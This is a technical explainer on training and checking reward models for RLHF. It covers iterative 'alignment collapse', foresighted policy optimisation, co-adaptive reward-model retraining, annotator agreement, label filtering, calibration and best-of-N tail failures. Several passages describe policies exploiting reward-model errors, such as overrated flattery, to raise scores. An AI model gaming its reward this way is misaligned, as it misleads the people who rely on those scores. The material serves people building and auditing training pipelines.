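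*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that standard training does not account for this feedback. Each response's score is its true quality plus an error, so the policy can raise its score by increasing either. Retraining may correct an error, but by then the policy has moved towards the responses that benefited from it, and it can then find new errors.

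They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, taking into account how a follower will respond. The policy leads, and the reward model follows by fitting itself to the policy's responses. A policy that anticipated the retraining would maximise

effective reward = current score + (g · I)

Here I is the response's influence, or how the reward model's parameters would shift if the response had slightly more weight in training. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that most increases the policy's average score, and the dot product measures how far the shift goes in that direction. The second term is negative when labelling the response would lower later scores. Standard reinforcement learning leaves this term out, and Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse".

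Calculating I exactly is impractical for a large model, so their method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), uses a simpler correction. In the version without pairs, this is

correction = −(score − true quality) × (sensitivity of the score)²

where the sensitivity is how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. Overrated responses lose reward, and underrated ones gain it. Since true quality is unknown in practice, another version of the method uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered the score, the method assumes that it is still too high and lowers it further.

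Foresight helps only if the labels are right. The extra term favours responses that will raise the policy's later scores, whatever the reason. If annotators like flattery, labelling a flattering response raises the scores of similar ones, so the extra term would reward the policy even more for flattery.

### Does the collapse happen?

In one test, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality was highest at one point. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. It received five new examples in each of 4,000 steps but trained only on the latest 50. With standard training, the policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away, while with FPO it converged close to that point. In these runs, FPO's correction used the true quality, which would not be available in a real project.

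The follow-up tests suggest simpler remedies. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse without FPO. Training the original small network on all past examples also brought the standard method close to the best point. Increasing the window from 50 to 500 examples, which still covered only the last 100 steps, did not consistently help. The collapse in this test therefore seems to depend on a reward model that is too simple and trains only on recent examples. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep old comparisons, and it makes the problem look less inevitable than the theory alone might suggest.

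Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps, with or without the FPO correction. At each step, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt and was trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the starting model stood in for annotators, and answers to which it assigned a higher probability per word counted as preferred. The trained policies then answered 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, and an AI judge compared their answers.

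| Comparison with standard training | FPO wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction uses the simulated annotator | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Correction uses changes in scores | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The 63% result overstates what a real project could achieve, because the correction consulted the simulated annotator about all eight candidates, while standard training used its label only for the chosen candidate. The 55% result needs no extra labels, but it is close to what chance could produce (p = 0.029 on a one-sided test). The test accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs, and each method was trained only once.

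The simulated annotator also limits what we can conclude about human preferences from the experiment. It favoured text that the starting model was likely to write, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy near its starting point, as a stronger KL penalty would. The comparisons also show only that FPO did better than standard training, not that standard training had collapsed.

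### Retraining on the policy's progress

Several methods update the reward model without new human labels. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, use the policy's own progress as a source of comparisons:

1. The current reward model ranks the policy's responses, and DPO trains a new policy on the rankings.
2. The old and new policies each answer a further set of prompts.
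3. The reward model trains on these pairs, with the new policy's answer labelled as better.
4. The updated reward model ranks responses for the next round of policy training.

Two safeguards limit the damage from a bad update, but both rely on the previous reward model's scores. The team uses these scores to keep the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, and to remove pairs in which the new answer scores far below the old one.

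The table compares Mutual-Taught with ordinary repeated DPO, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for length.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| DPO, one round | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| DPO, two rounds | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| DPO, three rounds | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Mutual-Taught, one policy update | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| Mutual-Taught, two policy updates | 54.1% | 38.4% |

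Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 after one policy update, before the reward model had changed. Something else in the method was therefore helping, perhaps the choice of checkpoint. The lead grew to 10.7 points after the second update, which suggests that retraining the reward model also helped. The updated reward model also matched GPT-4o on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from the method.

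It is less clear where the improvement comes from. Each pair has a new answer that always wins and an old answer that always loses, much like the best-versus-independent pairs in "Choosing which two responses to compare". By that section's formula, the best-fitting score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is under the new policy than under the old one, plus a constant. If the new policy were the exact optimum for the old reward model, this score would equal the old score divided by β, plus a constant, so the retrained reward model would rank all responses in the same order as before. Any improvement must come from departures from this ideal, such as how the networks generalise from limited data or the removal of suspicious pairs.

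The same calculation shows how an error can persist. Suppose the old policy flattered users in 20% of its answers and the new one does so in 60%, because the reward model scored flattery too highly. In 48% of pairs only the new answer flatters, and in 8% only the old one does. When only one answer flatters, it is therefore labelled the winner six times out of seven, so the best-fitting margin in favour of flattery is ln 6, or about 1.8, regardless of whether people like flattery. The filter may make this worse, because it removes new answers that the old reward model scored poorly.

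### Retraining on the reward model's own rankings

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every step of policy training. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations produced as the policy processes a response. To limit computation, they freeze most of the reward model and train only its scoring layer and the component that processes the hidden states. For each prompt, they label the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

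The hidden states may well contain useful information. Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. Adding R2M to a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points and the win rate on a summarisation task by 6.3 points.

However, as with the model-made labels in *West-of-N*, the training labels always agree with the scores that produced them. Huang and colleagues noticed that responses became more alike late in training and that the reward model gave them nearly equal scores. They added a loss term that spreads the scores out, which gives the policy a clearer signal. But if the responses are equally good, the term creates score differences that don't reflect quality, which is the problem Viswanathan and colleagues found with Wimbledon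 champions.

Their theory bounds the reward model's error by a constant plus a drift term that grows as the policy changes. Useful hidden states reduce the constant but don't change the drift term.

### Where a correction can come from

Correcting a reward model that overrates flattery requires evidence from outside the loop. The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues uses the original human labels, so it can correct an error that those labels already contradict. But it depends heavily on a few comparisons when the policy has changed a lot. In the running example, the overrated answers rose from 0.01% to 69% of responses. In a dataset of 50,000 original comparisons, ten that each include one such answer would then carry about 80% of the total weight. The method can make the weights more even by raising them to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, the ten comparisons would carry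 about 3%, which is more stable but adapts the reward model much less to the new policy.

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, keeps collecting new preference labels and adds them to the earlier ones. As in Xiong and colleagues' loop, an exploring policy generates one response in each pair, here so that the two responses differ in ways the existing comparisons cover poorly. Jia then considers every reward model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and trains the policy to improve on its predecessor under the least favourable of them.

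In the running example, the overrated answers' estimated margin of 1.0 rested on only ten labels, so a true margin of −0.4 was still plausible. A cautious policy would therefore have little reason to write more of them until new labels settled the question. Jia proves that the method approaches the best policy, with the number of comparisons quadrupling each time the permitted error halves. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the labels reflect that reward. If annotators prefer flattery, every reward model that fits their labels will score flattery higher, so even the least favourable one will reward the policy for it.

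## Checking the quality of the comparisons

New human labels can correct a reward model only if the labels are good. A team can check its annotators before collecting much data, the labels as they arrive, the whole dataset before training, and the reward model afterwards. Early checks save the most money, because one bad instruction can spoil thousands of comparisons, but only the last check shows what the reward model learned.

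### Choosing and instructing annotators

Annotators can be tested against known right answers, but these are hard to find for qualities like tone or helpfulness. Bai and colleagues checked workers' writing instead, guessing that those who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well. From the 20 or so most prolific workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, they kept those with the most sophisticated and varied conversations.

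Choosing annotators by their writing was quick, and it also selected people who wrote useful prompts. But good writing is only indirect evidence of good judgment. When the team later checked about 320 comparisons, its researchers agreed with the annotators 63% of the time, which was lower than in similar projects of the period.

Annotators received loose instructions and mostly used their own idea of what was helpful, though the team told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward honest responses. They still often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Opening a link takes seconds, so an instruction to open every link before choosing might have worked better than a general request to value honesty. Commercial projects now use much longer instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

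Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the responses to it. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the response that agrees with it. Having someone else compare the responses would reduce this bias, but it is impractical in a live conversation, where the next turn depends on which response is chosen.

How responses are displayed can also influence choices, so Bai and colleagues hid which response was slower when they tested best-of-N systems. *Llama 2* reports randomly swapping the order of the responses when GPT-4 was the judge, which is a sensible precaution with human annotators too.

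### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two people choosing at random between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When 50% agreement is expected by chance, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Anthropic's 63% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.26, and the 77% agreement between annotators and researchers in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project gives about 0.54.

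Chance agreement depends on which options the form gives annotators. Suppose they can also mark a tie, and each picks the first response 40% of the time, the second 40% and a tie 20%. Chance agreement is then 36%, and 63% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.42. Small samples also make the observed agreement quite uncertain. With 320 comparisons, the margin of error on Anthropic's figure is about 5 percentage points either way.

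Low agreement can come from careless annotators or from responses that are close in quality. If every pair had a true margin of 1.0, each label would favour the better response 73% of the time, and two careful annotators would agree on only 61% of pairs. Including some pairs in which one response is obviously worse helps to distinguish the two causes, because careful annotators should label almost all of those pairs correctly.

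High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are good either. Two people who always pick the longer response agree perfectly.

### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose annotators prefer one response 90% of the time, but 10% of all labels get flipped at random by misclicks or inattention. The share of labels favouring that response becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The first term counts correct labels that stay unchanged, and the second counts opposite labels that flip to match them. The table shows the effect on the margins a reward model would learn.

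| True preference | Share of labels after 10% flips | True margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Random label flips shrink every margin, the widest ones most, but they never reverse the order, so with enough data the reward model still ranks the responses correctly. Bai and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it had learned from the annotators' labels, probably because training averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

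A bias that annotators share does more damage. If annotators judge carefully 90% of the time and pick the longer response the other 10%, the longer of two equally good responses wins 55% of the time, which gives it a reward margin of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would favour the longer response by about 7 to 1. Collecting more labels would only make the reward model's estimate of this margin more precise.

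### Ties and strength ratings

Many pairs have no clear winner. Lambert describes a five-point rating scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice.

Dropping ties exaggerates the remaining preferences. If 30 of 100 annotators choose A, 20 choose B and 50 mark a tie, dropping the ties leaves A with 60% of the labels and a margin of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives A 55% and a margin of 0.20. Keeping ties also gives the reward model evidence that two responses deserve similar scores, which might have helped with the Wimbledon champions in the earlier example. A tie can also mean the annotator couldn't tell which response was better, so a form should offer "equally good" and "not sure" as separate options.

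Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The reward models were most accurate on the first group and little better than guessing on the last. Meta also used the ratings in training, through a margin loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here m is the extra amount by which the chosen response's score has to exceed the rejected response's. One version set m to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, from strongest to weakest. If the chosen response scores 1.0 higher, the loss is 0.31 with m = 0 and 2.13 with m = 3, so training pushes the scores of clearly different responses further apart. This improved accuracy on clearly separable pairs, which were already the easiest.

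The margin term also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A, and everyone gives their choice the strongest rating. The ordinary loss is smallest at a score difference of 2.2, which correctly predicts 90%. With m = 3, the loss is smallest at a difference of about 5.1, which the Bradley–Terry model would convert to 99.4%. A team that adds a margin term should therefore retune β and stop reading score differences as probabilities.

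Later evidence on the margin loss is mixed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently beat the alternatives tested. By contrast, *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) found that adjusting the margin to the reward model's confidence improved accuracy and downstream results. A margin term may be most useful when data is scarce.

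Strength ratings are a useful check even if the loss ignores them. As Meta's chat model improved, annotators gave a growing share of pairs the weakest rating. This could happen because the responses in each pair were closer in quality or because the annotators were tired. Including the same few pairs in every batch can distinguish these explanations, because the ratings on those pairs would change only if the annotators did.

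### What filtering removes

Teams often clean data by keeping only the comparisons on which annotators agree. For example, a team might have three annotators label every pair independently and keep only the unanimous results.

| True margin | Share of pairs kept | Margin in the kept labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 41% | 3 |
| 3 | 86% | 9 |

The filter, which requires three matching votes, keeps most of the easy pairs and discards about three-quarters of the closest ones. It can therefore remove many comparisons from the high-score tail, as can Anthropic's rule of dropping the weakest preferences. It also cubes the odds, which triples every margin. Training on all three labels separately would keep the 2–1 splits, which are useful information about close pairs.

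Filters should target causes of error unrelated to how close the responses are. For example, a label is worth dropping if the annotator failed the obvious control pairs or if a response didn't load properly.

For Llama 3, Meta removed pairs with similar responses. This saves effort on near-identical text, but similarly worded responses can still differ in quality, such as two solutions to an equation that match except for one wrong digit. Meta also created close pairs by having annotators improve some of the chosen responses. The edited response was then ranked highest, followed by the chosen response and the rejected one.

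A reward model can also be used to filter the data by removing labels that contradict its scores. This may catch careless mistakes, but it also removes labels that would correct the reward model's own mistakes. In the running example, about 2,100 new comparisons paired an answer of the overrated kind with one of another kind, and annotators would prefer the other answer in about 73% of them. A filter based on the old reward model would delete those roughly 1,500 labels and keep the 600 that repeat its error.

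### Checking the dataset as a whole

Public datasets often share prompts, so merging them can produce many duplicates. Duplicates give some prompts too much weight and inflate test accuracy if copies end up in both the training and test sets. Overlap between the sets is less obvious in multi-turn data. Anthropic's conversations produced about four comparisons each. If a team puts a random 5% of these comparisons in the test set, almost every test comparison will share a conversation with one in the training set. Assigning whole conversations to one set or the other avoids this.

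A team can check for length bias by predicting the labels from the difference in length alone. If that works nearly as well as the reward model, the model may be learning little else from the data. But longer answers may also be better, so the team should look separately at pairs of similar length, or pad some responses with sentences that add nothing and see whether the reward model scores them higher. The same checks work for headings, lists and other formatting. Lambert notes that length and formatting biases are easier to find and fix than a bias toward flattery, which reflects what people like. He also warns of prefix bias, where the opening of a response influences the choice too much.

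Separate histograms of reward-model scores for each source show whether a new batch adds high-scoring responses. As in Anthropic's project, though, they don't show whether those responses are good. Reading a random sample of the highest-scoring responses from each source takes little effort and helps check their quality.

Training reward models on each data source separately shows what that source contributes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on two public mixtures, Skywork and Tülu. The Skywork data helped most with safety and with recognising on-topic answers, while the Tülu data was better for factual accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average score with every base model tested.

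### Human and AI labels

*Skywork-Reward* describes open preference datasets as often noisy, with inconsistent labels and differences too subtle to learn from. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the developers cleaned such data using both people and AI models. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels, which language models then used as guidance to label more comparisons. The team trained a reward model on the results, looked at its mistakes on the verified set, and searched for similar comparisons to label next. In the second stage, models checked millions of existing labels without human help, and the team kept those that passed consistency tests.

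Human annotators therefore worked on cases the reward model was known to get wrong. But the second stage, like other model-based filters, can't catch an error that all the models make, because that error will pass every consistency test.

RewardBench 2 gives some evidence of how well AI models judge responses. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares a dedicated reward model with two general models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

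| Model | Average | Factual accuracy | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

Gemini was the best of the three at mathematics and the worst at judging factual accuracy and relevance, so a team should test an AI judge on each kind of prompt it will be used on. These models date from 2025, and newer judges are probably better. The factual-accuracy scores may overstate how well AI judges perform, because two language models supplied the answer key and the researchers kept only responses on which both agreed.

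The benchmark has no figures for paid annotators, so it can't show whether they would have done better than the AI models. To test this directly, researchers could have both label the same pairs, train a reward model on each set of labels, and ask a separate group of people to compare the resulting policies.

Repeating AI labels is cheap, but it helps less than repeating human labels. If one model labels a pair five times, its answers share the same biases, so high agreement shows only that the model is consistent. Having people relabel a random sample is a better check. With 400 relabelled pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The team should also sample extra pairs from the top of the score range, where mistakes do the most damage.

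### Calibration and accuracy near the top

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators prefer each response. To check this, a team groups held-out comparisons by margin, the difference between the two responses' scores, and measures how often annotators chose the higher-scoring response in each group. At a margin of 1.0, they should have chosen it 73% of the time.

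Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that annotators agreed with them somewhat more often than their margins predicted.

Calibration is a limited test of a reward model. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every comparison, which can be perfectly calibrated but is useless for ranking responses. Calibration is also measured against the labels, including the mistaken ones. In the example with 10% random flips, a reward model that predicts 82% looks perfectly calibrated, although the true preference is 90%. A reward model that is well calibrated on old responses may also be poorly calibrated on responses from a new policy.

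Measuring accuracy separately in each score band shows whether the reward model can order very good responses. Accuracy usually falls near the top, partly because the two responses in each pair are closer there. Comparing the observed accuracy with the average accuracy the reward model predicts helps separate the causes. If the margins in the top band predict 67% accuracy and annotators agree with the reward model 67% of the time, close pairs are enough to explain the fall. If annotators agree only 58% of the time, the reward model is overconfident in that band.

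The same measurement can test whether a new round of comparisons improved the scoring of top responses:

1. Set aside some of the new comparisons, by whole conversation, before any training.
2. Train one reward model on a mixture of old and new comparisons, and another on an equal number of old ones.
3. Use a third reward model to decide which of the reserved pairs belong in the top band, so that neither of the first two selects its own test.
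4. Compare the accuracy and calibration of the first two on those pairs.

With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a small gain may be chance.

### Reward models trained on separate halves

Accuracy on a fixed test set can't show what happens when a policy is optimized for high scores. Anthropic designed its split-half test, described in the first section, to show this. Scores from different reward models have different zero points, so the team first subtracted each model's average score on a shared set of responses.

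The scores diverged after about 150,000 reinforcement-learning samples, with the reward model used for training scoring the policy higher. The team repeated the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

This test needs no new labels, so a team can run it throughout training and stop when the scores diverge. But about 20 people supplied most of Anthropic's data, so a random split put the same people's habits in both halves. Splitting by annotator would also expose individual quirks, though not biases that all the annotators share.

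### Why scores overestimated human preference

A more direct check is to have people compare policies from different points in training. Bai and colleagues did this for their final online models and found that the reward model's scores implied a much larger improvement than annotators' choices did.

During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the human tests, the competing policies wrote every reply, so the conversations went in directions that the training prompts didn't cover.

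Score differences may also not add up. If A scores 2.0 higher than B and B scores 2.0 higher than C, the predicted win rate is 88% for A over B, 88% for B over C, and 98% for A over C. The first two predictions can be right while the third is too high. Finally, the reward model may overrate the policy's responses, which is likely when training has selected them for their scores.

To separate these effects, the team used the reward model to score the conversations from the human tests. The predicted improvement shrank considerably, so the change in conversations explained much of the gap. They then counted only which response scored higher, ignoring by how much. This had little effect, so exaggerated margins weren't the main problem. The remaining gap came from cases where the annotators chose the response that the reward model scored lower.

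A team that reports only the scores from training would therefore overstate its progress. Human comparisons in realistic conversations measure progress better, although they reflect the annotators' biases.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Benchmarks test a reward model on data that its developers didn't collect. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the chance that they were in a reward model's training data. Scores are about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop may come from the format, because the model has to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

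One part of the benchmark uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a model strongly prefers some right answers to others.

Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark scores predict practical results in best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 candidates, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tests.

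Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. The team trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good ones if they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model family or stage of training than the policy, or had learned from a different distribution of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a strong reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

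### Tail calibration

An average over a whole benchmark can also hide a fault at the very top of the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure this with a curve Q(u), the average true quality of the responses at score percentile u. The average quality of best-of-N winners is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

If Q rises all the way to the top, drawing more candidates never hurts on average. If Q falls near the top, a large enough N may make the results worse. At N = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so errors confined to that 1% can greatly affect the results while barely changing average accuracy. In one simulation, a reward model that ordered 83% of pairs correctly still made best-of-N worse at large N.

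If the highest-scoring of N responses is selected, the effect of raising N depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. When true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it, bell-curve errors let the quality of the selected responses keep improving with N. If extreme errors are common enough, though, that quality eventually falls back to the average of all responses. Even bell-curve errors can make selection worse than picking at random if they are largest for bad responses.

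Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on PPE, a public dataset described in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The dataset has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses whose correctness a program can check. They evaluated 13 reward models on five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32.

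The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all on a programming test. With Eurus-RM-7B, N = 2 worked best, and accuracy had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as N exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

Gui and colleagues then used half the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test whether it helped. Limits clearly helped in nine of 130 tests. The tail measure predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail measure also shows which values of N are at risk. In the six bad combinations, limiting N raised accuracy by about 9 points on average.

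The study doesn't rule out problems beyond 32 candidates, and reinforcement learning may produce responses that no sample of that size would include. The study also requires answers that a program can check. For open-ended writing, a team could ask annotators to compare the highest-scoring candidate with a random one from the same set. If annotators don't prefer the highest-scoring candidate clearly more than half the time, the reward model isn't ready for heavy optimisation on that kind of prompt.

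### Faults and blind spots

Each check can miss faults that another would find.

| Check | Fault it can find | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading annotators' prompts | Careless or repetitive work | Good writers with poor judgment |
| Agreement and kappa | Random choices, unclear instructions | Biases that annotators share |
| Repeated control pairs | Tiredness, changing standards | Mistakes on other kinds of pair |
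| Ties and strength ratings | Pairs too close for a reliable label | Confident mistakes |
| Search for duplicates | Overweighted prompts, leaks into the test set | Reworded copies |
| Predicting labels from length or style | Labels that follow surface features | Features nobody measured |
| Score histograms by source | Too few high-scoring responses | Overrated responses |
| Human relabelling of AI labels | Errors peculiar to the AI labeller | Errors that people also make |
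| Calibration curve | Overconfident or underconfident scores | Noisy labels, unfamiliar responses |
| Accuracy by score band | Poor ordering of top responses | Kinds of response missing from the test set |
| Reward models from separate halves | Errors peculiar to one half | Errors in both halves |
| Predicted against observed preference | Scores rising faster than human approval | Flattery and other things people like |
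| RewardBench 2 | Weak skills on unfamiliar prompts | Poor fit with a particular policy |
| Tail calibration | Top-scoring responses that are worse than average | Larger N, answers that no program can check |
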